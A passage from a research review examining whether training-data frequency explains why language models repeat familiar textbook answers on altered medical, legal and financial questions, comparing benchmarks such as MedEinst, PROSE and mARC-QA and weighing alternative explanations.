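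To find such triggers, Sun and colleagues took prompts that had produced a false answer, kept part of each and replaced the rest with other text. They looked for the part that most reliably brought the false answer back. For OLMo 7B, they then searched Dolma for documents containing the trigger and calculated what share also contained the false answer. This share correlated with how often the trigger reproduced the error (0.72).

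That is the best match between counts and wrong answers in any of these studies, and the counts come from a model's own training data. It doesn't fully separate association from popularity, because an answer that is common everywhere will also be common in documents containing the trigger. The prompts also asked for things like software packages, references and biographies, where the model may not have known the right answer, rather than posing altered questions.

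Zhang and colleagues ran a small test that is closer to answer override. When they asked OLMo who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it answered Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 mentions in Dolma for the positive version and 7,265 for the negative one. The second number seems very high for such an odd description, so the search probably picked up many irrelevant sentences. They report only five such examples, all errors, so the counts can't show whether a higher ratio makes override more likely.

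The best causal evidence comes from an experiment on gender stereotypes. Nadkarni and colleagues used sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked who the pronoun refers to. They selected sentence pairs in which a model answered correctly when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession and incorrectly when it didn't. They then swapped the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned those professions and retrained the model. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of sentence shrank in both OLMo 2 models.

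This edit changed how often each profession appeared with "he" or "she", but not how often the profession appeared overall. The result therefore shows that the frequency of an association can help lead a model to an answer that contradicts the sentence it is given, even when the overall frequency stays the same. The models were small and at an early stage of training, and the test differs from an altered question because changing the pronoun doesn't change the right answer.

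On this evidence, the frequency explanation is more plausible if "frequent" means that an answer often appears with a particular kind of case. The fame test counts against the idea that models simply favour popular answers, and the pronoun experiment shows that associations can have an effect of their own. The argument from Bayes' rule also depends on association, because its prior is the probability of an answer given the familiar facts. But none of these studies compared counts with errors on altered professional questions. Researchers could start by running the program from *Counting Clues* on pairs of original and altered medical cases and checking whether models override the changed fact more often when the counts still favour the original diagnosis.

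## Altered questions in medicine, law and finance

The best recent tests in medicine and law pair each original question with an altered version and record whether wrong answers to the altered version match the correct answer to the original. These tests can show that models give the textbook answer to altered questions, but not that training-data frequency is the cause, because they don't measure how often the familiar case appears in training text.

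### Medical cases with one finding changed

The 5,383 pairs in *MedEinst* come from DDXPlus, a large collection of structured patient records. Chen and colleagues had a language model turn each record into a patient's own account. The model then replaced the finding that separated the correct diagnosis from its closest rival with one that pointed to the rival.

Both questions in one pair describe a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain, shortness of breath and low oxygen, whose relative has had a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). In the original, he has also had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the altered version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein), and the correct diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lungs. The baseline model diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

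Chen and colleagues tested 15 models and two systems in which several copies of a model work together. These are some of the results:

| Model | Originals right | Override rate | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 11.0% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 45.0% | 66.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.2% | 46.1% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 12.4% |
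| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 3.2% |

The override rate is a share of the originals that a model solved, while the other two columns are shares of all pairs. Converting GPT-5's percentages into pairs makes them easier to compare:

| GPT-5's answers | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of solved originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wrong | 2,460 | 45.7% | – |
| Original right, same diagnosis repeated for the altered version | 1,516 | 28.2% | 51.9% |
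| Both right | 849 | 15.8% | 29.0% |
| Original right, some other wrong answer for the altered version | 558 | 10.4% | 19.1% |

GPT-5 clearly showed override on about 28% of the pairs. It also got nearly half of the originals wrong, a high rate for questions that are supposed to be familiar. This is probably because Chen and colleagues kept only records in which the probabilities of the correct diagnosis and its rival differed by less than 0.5%, so even the originals are close calls.

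This selection also makes the override rate harder to interpret. A model that narrowed each case to the two rival diagnoses, overlooked the changed finding and picked one at random would have an override rate of about 50%. Even a test with 49 diseases can therefore have the same problem as two-answer legal questions.

GPT-5 repeated the original diagnosis 1,516 times and switched to the correct one 849 times. Random guessing between the two would have produced each about equally often, so GPT-5 wasn't simply guessing. It may have had a lasting preference for one of the two diseases, or it may have kept returning to the original diagnosis because of the unchanged findings.

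To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could count the pairs in which a model gives the original version's diagnosis both times and the pairs in which it gives the altered version's diagnosis both times. If training text favours pneumothorax over embolism for patients like the young smoker, a model should often diagnose pneumothorax in both versions and rarely diagnose embolism in both, whichever version counts as the original. The published rates leave out the second kind of pair.

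### Do stronger priors explain the medical errors?

Chen and colleagues think that models that fit general medical data better also develop stronger priors, which then filter out unlikely evidence. They point out that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most original questions of the 15 models but still had override rates above 50%.

The pattern is weak. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between accuracy on the original questions and the override rate is about 0.5 across the 15 models. It falls to about 0.3 without the two weakest models, both small medical models. Chen and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between model size and robustness.

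Cases where two diagnoses are almost equally probable in the source data are a bigger problem for this reading, because such data can't produce a strong prior for one of them. The prior could come from the models' training text, but Chen and colleagues took no counts from any training corpus. Their comparison of diseases can't replace those counts, because they describe flu as a common diagnosis that can distract models from a rarer one, but elsewhere use it as an example of a disease with a weaker prior. Without counts, the explanation can fit almost any pattern across diseases.

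The researchers' remedy is also evidence against a fixed trade-off between high accuracy and a low override rate. They built a system around Qwen3-32B that lists the patient's findings, looks up evidence for and against each diagnosis and checks what is missing. Accuracy on the original questions rose from 40.3% to 69.5%, while the override rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. The system also drew on medical databases and solved training cases, so the improvement doesn't show that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

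Three of the tested models, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the pairs. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of them accepted that the altered case pointed to the new diagnosis. This screening makes missing knowledge a less likely cause of their errors, although accepting a proposed diagnosis is easier than finding it. It also means that these models helped decide which answers were correct in their own test.

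Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% of them valid. But Chen and colleagues don't report how well doctors diagnose the cases without knowing the intended answer. A young smoker with sudden chest pain, a family history of pneumothorax and an earlier blood clot could still have a pneumothorax, and a doctor would probably want a scan before ruling it out. Some of the repeated diagnoses may therefore be reasonable.

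GPT-5 also classified the reasoning behind its own errors, and experts checked a sample. In over 35% of the errors, it never mentioned the changed finding. In the rest, which were most of the errors, it mentioned the finding but analysed it too little or, less often, invented a way to make it fit the old diagnosis, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the surgeon's riddle.

### Medical questions without an original

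Chen and colleagues call the tendency they measure the *Einstellung* effect, a psychologist's term for sticking with a familiar approach when it no longer works. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, tried to provoke the same effect with 100 new questions, which they named mARC-QA. The questions follow the multiple-choice format of the US medical licensing exam and use several methods:

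- Some combine a familiar cue with a fact that rules out the usual conclusion. A patient is taking a drug that prevents clotting, which in exam questions often leads to a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain.
- Others give a test result close to the level at which doctors normally act, together with a reason why that level doesn't apply.
- Others leave out something a doctor would need to know. Just over half of the questions (53) include an option to seek more information.

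Three physicians reviewed the questions, and a majority had to agree that each one was reasonable for a medical graduate. Five other doctors took the test and scored 66% on average. Every model scored lower, even when prompted to reason step by step. The best four were DeepSeek-R1 (52%), DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both 50%), and OpenAI's o1 (48%).

One question involves measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb. o1 followed the usual routine of rechecking the reading and falsely claimed that special cuffs can measure blood pressure on the forehead. In another question, about a patient who appears to be unconscious, GPT-4o didn't choose the obvious first step of trying to wake them.

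These answers look like override, but the test can't measure how common it is. The questions have no original versions, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model would have solved the familiar case. Kim and colleagues wrote wrong options that they expected to be frequent in training text, but they didn't count how often those options appear in a corpus, and their overall scores don't separate choosing those options from making other errors. They draw on McCoy and colleagues for the explanation and acknowledge that the expert review doesn't establish that the questions measure the *Einstellung* effect.

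Some questions also seem to be hard for other reasons, since at least three of the five doctors were wrong on 20 of the 100. DeepSeek-R1 was reliably right on nine of those 20, apparently because its answers fit the facts in the question when most of the doctors' answers didn't. The gap of 14 percentage points between the doctors and DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence about current systems, because there were only five doctors and the model dates from January 2025.

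### When models follow the prompt too closely

*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found that models mostly accept a clinical trial in which a toaster improves patients' health. This suggests that learned medical knowledge does not generally outweigh the prompt.

The researchers started with 203 questions from expert reviews of medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, and the prompt includes the trial reports. They then replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the reports with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance such as mustard gas.

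Without the reports, the nine models often chose "uncertain", so their answers partly reflected how implausible the treatments were. With the altered reports, they mostly gave the same kinds of answers as for the real treatments. Telling them to be sceptical helped only a little, and even then no model chose "uncertain" on average more than 13 percentage points more often for the false treatments than for the real ones.

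The models' reasoning occasionally showed that they had detected something odd. One model's reasoning included the idea that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. In a case study of Qwen2.5 7B, the model's internal representation of "toaster" came to resemble that of a real treatment after about six mentions in the altered reports. This didn't happen when the researchers scattered the word through unrelated trial sentences.

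These results show that models don't always favor what they learned over what they read, as Kawada and Kellis's work on proposed answers also did. But they don't contradict *MedEinst*, because a trial report states its result directly and names the treatment repeatedly, while an altered case usually mentions the changed finding once and leaves the model to infer its significance. The frequency explanation requires only that models underweight facts like that changed finding.

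This also isn't a test of answer override, even though it has original and altered versions. The questions ask what the given studies show, and the results are the same whether the treatment is a medicine or a toaster. Repeating the original answer is therefore defensible, though unwise without a warning. The behaviour could even be a different kind of frequency effect, since summarising a trial is a very common task in medical text and the models may have continued with it despite the one detail that should have stopped them.

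### Criminal charges with one condition changed

Two early legal studies fit the view that models do better with familiar material. In 2023, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote simple artificial statutes that GPT-3 couldn't have seen in training, and it did poorly on questions about them. In 2024, Dahl and colleagues found that models invented fewer facts about prominent US court cases than about obscure ones. Neither study included a familiar case in which a changed fact made the usual answer wrong.

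Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) come much closer in *PROSE*. They took Chinese criminal cases in which the facts establish a charge and changed one decisive condition so that the charge no longer holds. For example, the defendant may now be below the age of criminal responsibility or may have acted in self-defense. A language model drafted the changes, two people with training in criminal law reviewed every pair of original and altered cases, and a law professor settled their disagreements. The final set has 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges.

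Wang and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, on 1,150 of the pairs. The published repair percentages imply that Qwen said the charge was established in both versions of 617 pairs (54%), and GLM in both versions of 518 (45%). Both rates are well above the 25% or so expected from random guessing.

A second test suggests that the models have a more general tendency to accept charges. The researchers removed evidence from other cases until the remaining facts no longer established the charge, or until only the accusation was left. On cases from a collection called Criminal-S, Qwen still said the charge was established in 63% of these versions, and GLM did so in 84%. When the evidence was sufficient, Qwen wrongly rejected the charge in only about 3% of cases and GLM in less than 1%.

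Frequency could explain this, since published criminal judgments mostly end in convictions. But the models might be influenced by how common "guilty" is across criminal law, rather than by how often it appears with a particular charge and set of facts. A tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same errors. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often either verdict appears in the models' training text.

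One comparison by Wang and colleagues does help to separate a strong prior from weak use of the evidence. They subtracted the same amount from the model's score for "established" in every case. This is like weakening a general prior for guilt, because in the log-odds version of Bayes' rule a prior adds a fixed amount in favour of an answer, whatever the evidence. They compared the subtraction with their own method, a small edit to the model's parameters calculated from matched pairs. They chose the size of the subtraction so that both methods corrected the same share of wrongful guilty verdicts.

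| | Correct guilty verdicts lost, fixed subtraction | Correct guilty verdicts lost, parameter edit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.5% | 8.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 24.3% | 7.1% |

The fixed subtraction did much more damage than the edit. The two should have worked about equally well if the only problem were too strong a prior for guilt, so the result suggests that the models also gave the decisive condition too little weight. This evidence is weaker if the models have very different priors for different charges, because then no single subtraction could be right for all of them.

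The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 9,181 pairs containing equal numbers of established and unestablished charges. This corrected about 95% of the errors on similar pairs, but on the Criminal-S cases with insufficient evidence, the share of wrongful guilty verdicts rose to about 97% for both models. The models had evidently learned to recognise how the pairs were written rather than to judge whether the evidence was sufficient. Changing the much larger pretraining corpus might have a different effect.

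### Changed questions about the same facts

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited But Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case the same and changed the legal authority. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical correspondence without consent. The question in one prompt is whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and in the other whether it violates Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the law should answer that only Article 8 was violated.

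Seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters usually named the correct authority when told to name one, but their verdicts changed much less reliably when the authority changed. In the human rights cases, six of the models changed their verdict between 31% and 59% of the time on the main pair of articles. An unchanged verdict isn't necessarily wrong, because conduct can violate both articles or neither.

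The clearest figures are for confidentiality agreements, where each model had 12 cases in which the two questions had different correct answers. Six models changed their answer in 50% to 67% of these cases. In the other four to six, a model gave the same answer to both questions, so it must have got at least one wrong. Twelve cases is a small sample, and some of the changes may be noise. In the human rights cases, rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14% to 23% of the verdicts.

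This is evidence that a decisive part of the prompt can have too little influence on a legal answer. It doesn't test override, because neither question is the prototypical version of the other. Sadhu and colleagues also didn't measure how often the two authorities or their usual outcomes appear in training text.

Another part of the study replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and asked models which of five legal holdings fits the passage. The models changed their answer at most 22% of the time. Here the stability could be a good sign, because the rest of the passage may be enough to identify the holding.

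### Reworded questions

Rewording a question without changing its answer tests whether a model relies on familiar wording. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) used GPT-4o to reword 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. The new versions described the main people, places or concepts indirectly instead of naming them. On about 17 professional law questions, the average accuracy of six models fell from 63.5% to 43.7%.

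That is a large drop, but it is only between three and four questions per model. Indirect descriptions can also make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. The published averages don't match either. Accuracy across all subjects falls by 7 percentage points in the comparison of models and by 11.5 in the comparison of subjects, although both cover the same six models and 100 questions.

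Reddy M and Karmakar looked for a link with exposure. They searched the web for other MMLU questions and checked whether the results contained both the question's wording and the correct answer. They argue that law showed a large drop because its questions are widely available online. But no law subject is among the 15 most exposed subjects they list, and the 12.7% they cite is an average for all professional subjects. A web search is also a rough substitute for counts from training data. Even a stronger link would show that familiar wording helps models find the right answer, not that it leads them to a wrong one when a fact changes.

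The studies differ on each point that matters for the frequency explanation:

| Study | Original and altered versions | Correct answer changes | Wrong answers compared with the familiar one | Frequency measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No original | Only in examples | No |
| Mo and colleagues | Yes | Not clearly | Yes | No |
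| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only two answers | No |
| Sadhu and colleagues | Same facts, different legal question | In some cases | No familiar answer | No |
| Reddy M and Karmakar | Yes | No | No | Web search for other questions |

### When the law itself changes

An amendment to a statute can make a correct textbook answer wrong overnight, while years of text stating the old rule remain online. Amended laws are therefore a good place to look for the effect of training-data frequency.

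*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested five judgment-prediction systems on 31 kinds of statutory change and found that they had serious difficulty with the revised law. *TW-LegalBench* (2026), a later test on Taiwanese law, describes the errors as a return to outdated legal concepts from the training data.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Indian contract law. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity answered between 80% and 100% of questions correctly on basic topics such as offer and acceptance. Ten other questions concerned a 2018 amendment to the law on specific relief, which includes court orders to carry out a contract. ChatGPT got seven right, Perplexity six and Meta AI five. The wrong answers tended to reflect the law as it stood before the amendment, and the paper suggests that older court decisions had too much influence on the models.

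This fits the frequency explanation well, but ten questions is a small sample, and questions about an amendment may be harder than questions about offer and acceptance. The models may also have been out of date and never learned the new rule. That is a different problem from answer override, which requires the prompt to state what has changed, and it has a simpler remedy.

Most legal benchmarks can't measure how common such errors are. *NitiBench+* (2026) audits 53 legal benchmarks. Of these, 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but only nine record which version of a statute applies, and none grades models on the version they use.

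### Tax, accounting and financial news

Finance has fewer relevant tests. The closest, *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026), examines what models do when a financial question depends on a fact the user hasn't given. In one experiment, the researchers removed a client's tax residency from a profile. Gemini 3.1 Pro filled in "resident" in all 15 runs in which it read the profile. When the researchers supplied the fact and required Gemini to look for it, the model answered correctly every time.

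Filling in "resident" shows what the model assumes by default. It isn't override, because no stated fact contradicts the assumption. The default may reflect how often financial text concerns residents, but the researchers didn't measure this.

Their results for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, show two other ways in which a financial answer can go wrong. The model got the tax wrong in all five runs when the prompt gave only the facts of one case, but got it right in all five when the prompt also included the current rule, so its information about the rule was probably missing or outdated. In another test, it applied a 30% withholding tax only when asked for the amount after tax, and then it did so in all ten runs. It could apply the tax but didn't treat it as part of the original question. In both situations, an answer that didn't change with the question could easily be mistaken for the influence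 of a familiar case.

Other financial tests change texts for different purposes. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) has 1,826 pairs of original and altered news paragraphs, but it tests whether models detect the manipulation, not whether they can answer a question whose answer has changed. *BizFinBench.v2* (2026) tests reasoning from hypothetical changes to financial data or policy. For tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) replaces words with close synonyms, such as "furnished" with "provided". Like the reworded MMLU questions, this tests whether models rely on having seen the material before. None of these tests measures how often the familiar answer appears in training data.

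Accounting might be a good subject for such a test. Reddy M and Karmakar found four of nine professional accounting questions online with their answers, one of the higher rates for any subject. They didn't reword any accounting questions, and nobody in these studies changed an accounting threshold to check whether models kept applying the old one.

Researchers can also measure the effect with tax rates and other official figures. *norregel* (2026) tests models on figures in Norwegian law on a particular date, including tax rates and student support. It separates answers that were correct at an earlier date from answers that were never correct, as a paired design separates the original question's answer from other mistakes. Some figures change every year, while others stay the same for much longer and probably appear in more text. Researchers could state the new figure in the prompt and test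 whether models are more likely to give the old one if it was in force for many years.

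## Other explanations for the same errors

A model may answer "unenforceable" in Rosa's case for reasons that have little to do with how often oral land sales appear in its training text. It may have treated the letter as a mistake, overlooked it, or never learned why it matters. Researchers can test these explanations because each predicts something that the frequency explanation doesn't. Some turn out to be compatible with the frequency explanation.

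### Taking the change for a slip

People make typos, and a good assistant often answers the question they meant to ask. If a model gives the textbook answer because it treats the changed fact as a mistake, telling it that the wording is deliberate should remove the error. If the familiar answer influences the output more than the changed fact does, the instruction should help much less, because it adds nothing to what the model has learned about that fact.

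Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, ran this test on 158 pairs of short problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary-school level. One original asks when two cars will meet if they drive towards each other from cities 300 km apart. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. More than 20 models scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals. When the researchers told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal wording, scores on the altered problems were still 47 points below those on the originals.

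The instruction raised OpenAI o1's score on the altered problems from 30% to 41%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 23% to 26%. It also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. The researchers found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by refusing to say whether a game was fair until someone defined "fair".

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a somewhat larger benefit. The researchers altered competition mathematics problems and told Qwen3-32B that the text contained no typos. The best of three versions of this hint raised accuracy on the altered problems from 30% to 43%, compared with 73% on the originals.

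Models do treat odd wording as a mistake. One of Jang and colleagues' prompts included a statement that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and a model treated that statement as a typo. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) secretly replaced "the" with "doormat" in a model's own answer about the English alphabet, and the model attributed the typo to the user. A model that discounts the prompt this readily might also discount a note that the wording is correct, so the small effect of such notes doesn't completely rule out this explanation.

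The slip explanation also overlaps with the frequency explanation. A model can treat a phrase as a slip only if it has learned what people usually ask, and it probably learns that from frequent questions. A change as long as Rosa's letter is also hard to read as a slip.

### Missing the detail

A model might also process the changed fact incorrectly. If so, it should make similar errors on unfamiliar questions that have no well-known answer.

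Negation is the clearest example. Fouilhé and colleagues added "not" to false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. The smallest Pythia model answered "London" about as often as before. For the largest, with 12 billion parameters, adding "not" cut these answers by 42 percentage points. Frequency can't explain the small model's mistake, because London isn't the usual answer to a question about Poland.

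Models can also overlook a wrong word that resembles the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used questions that call Snoopy a cat, although he is a dog. Many people don't notice, and an early version of ChatGPT also tended to miss errors when the wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) reports that models analysing literature missed alterations to well-known passages, but they also missed changes of tense, an error that, unlike the first, doesn't require a familiar original.

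However, models often notice the altered detail and still give a wrong answer. Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge whether the solution showed an understanding of the altered condition. Among the solutions to altered puzzles that did, between 20% and 62% were still wrong, depending on the model. Similarly, in *MedEinst*, GPT-5 mentioned the changed finding in most of its errors.

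A method that Zhang and colleagues developed to reduce override gives more direct evidence. It computes a model's next-token log probabilities with the full prompt and again with the neglected detail hidden, then subtracts the second set from the first. This removes much of what the model would have said without the detail. The method raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 29% to 42% on a test that asks for unusual endings to well-known proverbs. If the detail had made no difference to the model, the two sets would have been identical and subtracting them would not have helped. The detail was therefore having some effect, but too little to change the answer. The model still failed on more than half of the proverbs, and it may have missed the detail in many of those.

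### Not knowing the exception

If a model never learned the exception, it should also get a direct question about it wrong. TrapQA's probe questions showed that missing knowledge causes only some of the errors about scientists. Missing knowledge is an even less likely cause of errors on the altered school problems, because a model that can calculate when two cars will meet has surely learned that cars driving apart won't meet.

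Many professional exceptions are obscure, and the tests in medicine and law mostly didn't check separately whether models knew the decisive rule, so nobody can say how many of those errors come from ignorance. Frequency might matter here too, since a model is less likely to learn an exception that few pages cover. But that would be a shortage of text about the exception, not an excess of text about the standard case. More text about the exception should fix the first problem, but the second needs a different remedy because the model already knows the exception and fails to use it.

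### Learning the answer after pretraining

Developers often train models on exam-style questions after pretraining, and this later training could have taught the model the textbook answer. If so, the pretrained model, called the *base model*, should rarely give that answer to altered questions, and the finished assistant should give it much more often. If pretraining is responsible, the base model should already make this error.

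*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents screenshots as evidence that developers trained recent models on the famous question of how many Rs are in "strawberry". Leading models now answer it correctly, but slight variations still caused errors in late 2025. One variation misspelled the word with an extra R and added a distracting remark in brackets. The examples are a small selection from attempts to make the models fail. The question had also been widespread online for two years by then, so models could have learned the answer in pretraining.

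Later training may also teach conventions about how to answer. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models can set such conventions aside. In one example, a model should have corrected a faulty multiple-choice question about typos, but it picked an option and invented a reason why "then" was a typo. A model that has learned to always pick an option may give a familiar answer because the format seems to require an answer.

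Comparisons of base models with their finished versions are more informative. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, gave three such pairs false statements, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and measured how often the models went along with them:

| Model family | One-sentence statement, base | One-sentence statement, instruction-tuned | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, instruction-tuned |
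|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 26% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 65% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87% | 37% | 100% | 99% |

Instruction tuning made the models much more likely to reject a short statement that contradicted what they had learned, without needing to teach them new answers. Pandere and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They found that mostly the same heads resolved the conflict before and after tuning, but tuning had changed how strongly those heads acted. Pretraining could therefore supply the textbook answer, while later training determines how easily a fact in the prompt can override it.

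But the direction of the effect differs between developers. In Fouilhé and colleagues' test with false capitals, post-training made Qwen3 models 10 percentage points less likely to give the remembered capital and the instruction-tuned Ministral models 41 points more likely to do so. The researchers left out the chat format that post-trained models normally receive, which may have affected these results. Both studies also used false statements, which a model is often right to reject, whereas the changed fact in an altered question is true within that question.

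### Striking cues

A single vivid detail might draw a model to an answer even if the two rarely appear together in training text. *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, a July 2026 preprint by Nadkarni and Omar, uses 100 groups of medical cases in which such details suggest something other than the most probable diagnosis. In one group, the first version describes a 22-year-old man who has had a fever, a cough and muscle aches for five days. The official answer is an upper respiratory infection, such as a cold. The second version adds that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, which suggests malaria, but the official answer stays the same.

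The researchers tested 22 models with reasoning turned off. They also gave a subset of 21 groups to 47 doctors, medical students and other clinicians. Everyone chose from the same four diagnoses with and without the cue:

| | Chose the cue's diagnosis, no cue | Chose the cue's diagnosis, with cue | Correct, no cue | Correct, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 clinicians | 2% | 28% | 86% | 55% |
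| 22 models | 1% | 85% | 91% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59% | 99% | 39% |

In a sense, this is the reverse of answer override, because the models abandoned the common diagnosis over one added fact instead of keeping it despite that fact. This is strong evidence against the idea that models simply prefer the most common disease, but much weaker evidence against the frequency explanation in terms of association. Exam writers rarely mention a trip to Nigeria unless it matters, so "fever after a trip to Nigeria" may itself be a standard case whose usual answer is malaria. To show that vividness has an effect on its own, researchers would need equally striking details that seldom appear with the tempting diagnosis in training text. Nadkarni and Omar didn't count how often their details appear with it.

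The official answers are also open to question. Physicians on the research team checked that no cue made the diagnosis it suggested the most probable one. Outside clinicians' 86% agreement supports the official answers only for the versions without a cue, and agreement fell to 55% with the cue. A doctor would want to test a feverish patient just back from Nigeria for malaria even if a cold were more likely. Some models may have named the diagnosis a doctor would worry about, although the prompt asked for the most probable one.

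Across all 100 groups, the three strongest models chose the cue's diagnosis 51% of the time with the cue and 23% without it, a smaller effect than in the subset. An instruction to prioritise base rates, meaning how common each disease is, lowered these figures to 26% and 16%. With this instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 was 75% accurate both with and without the cue. The models could evidently give the cue less weight when told to, but the instruction listed travel, occupation and family history as details to treat with caution, so it came close to telling them which detail was misleading.

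### When the usual answer is right

Doctors are often right to rely on a prior. Suppose that, of 1,000 patients with the same symptoms, 950 have a common disease and 50 have a rare one. A test is positive in 95 of the patients with the common disease and 30 of those with the rare one. A positive result is six times as likely in a patient with the rare disease, but 76% of the patients who test positive have the common one, so a doctor who diagnosed the rare disease after every positive test would usually be wrong.

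If the test is instead positive in only 10 of the patients with the common disease, a positive result means a 75% chance of the rare disease, and a doctor who still diagnosed the common one would usually be wrong. The prior odds favour the common disease by 19 to 1 in both situations, so the common diagnosis stops being the best answer when the new fact favours the rare disease by more than 19 to 1.

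By the same test, a language model is wrong to give the usual answer if the stated fact is strong enough to outweigh the true prior odds. Rosa's letter requires hardly any calculation, because the law makes the agreement enforceable no matter how many other oral land sales are unenforceable. The prior also has to come from the right population. Medical text probably discusses rare diseases far more often than doctors see them, so frequencies in a training corpus can be a poor guide to how common diseases are in a clinic, even for a model that uses Bayes' rule perfectly.

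Whether the model should rely on the prompt also matters. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) asked yes-or-no questions about treatments. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time without any documents, 98% with a correct document and 65% with an incorrect one. When the document was wrong, the model would have done better to rely on its memory, but the prompt told it to answer from the document, so some of these errors may result from following that instruction. *Task Matters* (2025) uses separate tasks that require the prompt, the model's own knowledge or both. An altered exam question requires both, because the facts of the case come from the prompt and the rule that applies to them usually comes from memory.

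### Flawed questions

Some of these apparent errors may come from badly written tests. It is hard to change a problem so that it has exactly one new answer. Jang and colleagues generated 450 variations of competition problems and kept only 34 after checking that each was valid, solvable and different enough from the original. Some of their altered puzzles had several plausible answers, so they added instructions, such as asking for the simplest valid solution.

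If ambiguity explains the errors, people should struggle with the same questions, and the errors should largely disappear when testers accept every defensible answer. But people did well on the altered riddles, and Fascendini and colleagues found that, even under this lenient scoring, all nine models justified their answers correctly less often for the altered riddles than for the originals.

A question can also be misleading without being ambiguous. Asking how many hours two cars will take to meet implies that they will meet. Yan and colleagues included 32 text problems with no solution, and initially no model identified more than 15% of them as unsolvable. When they added the instruction about literal wording and one example of an unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 improved from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3% to 11%. At least for GPT-4.5, much of the difficulty seems to have come from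 treating every problem as solvable, which is different from remembering the answer to a particular problem.

The format of a test can change the results even more. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies of prompts that contradicted what models had learned. In one, which swapped a name in a passage, models kept to their remembered answer 47% of the time. In the other, which used fluent passages written to support the false answer, they followed the prompt 96% of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating a false capital twice instead of once was enough to make every Pythia model follow it at least 85% of the time. An override rate measured in one format is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another. Testers could state the changed fact once in some prompts and twice in others to see how much repetition affects the override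 rate.

### Training models on an invented rule

Controlled training avoids many of these problems, because the researchers decide what a model sees and how often. In the closest experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned existing models on invented facts. The design was much the same as in the team's later experiments with random tokens. The table shows how often the frequent answer replaced the rare one, relative to accuracy on the frequent questions:

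| What determined the answer | Llama 2 7B, ratio 10:1 | Llama 2 7B, ratio 100:1 | Mistral 7B, ratio 10:1 | Mistral 7B, ratio 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time of an event | 46% | 71% | 37% | 59% |
| Place of an event | 51% | 74% | 50% | 71% |
| A person's gender | 58% | 68% | 51% | 75% |
| The word "not" | 73% | 83% | 74% | 88% |

The errors increased with the ratio in every row, as the frequency explanation predicts. The type of detail also mattered, since both models made more errors on negated questions at 10 to 1 than on questions about time at 100 to 1. Poor handling of negation and an imbalance in the training data therefore seem to add to each other. The experiment also shows that frequency in later training can produce these errors, so the explanation based on exam-style training may be the frequency explanation applied to a different set of texts.

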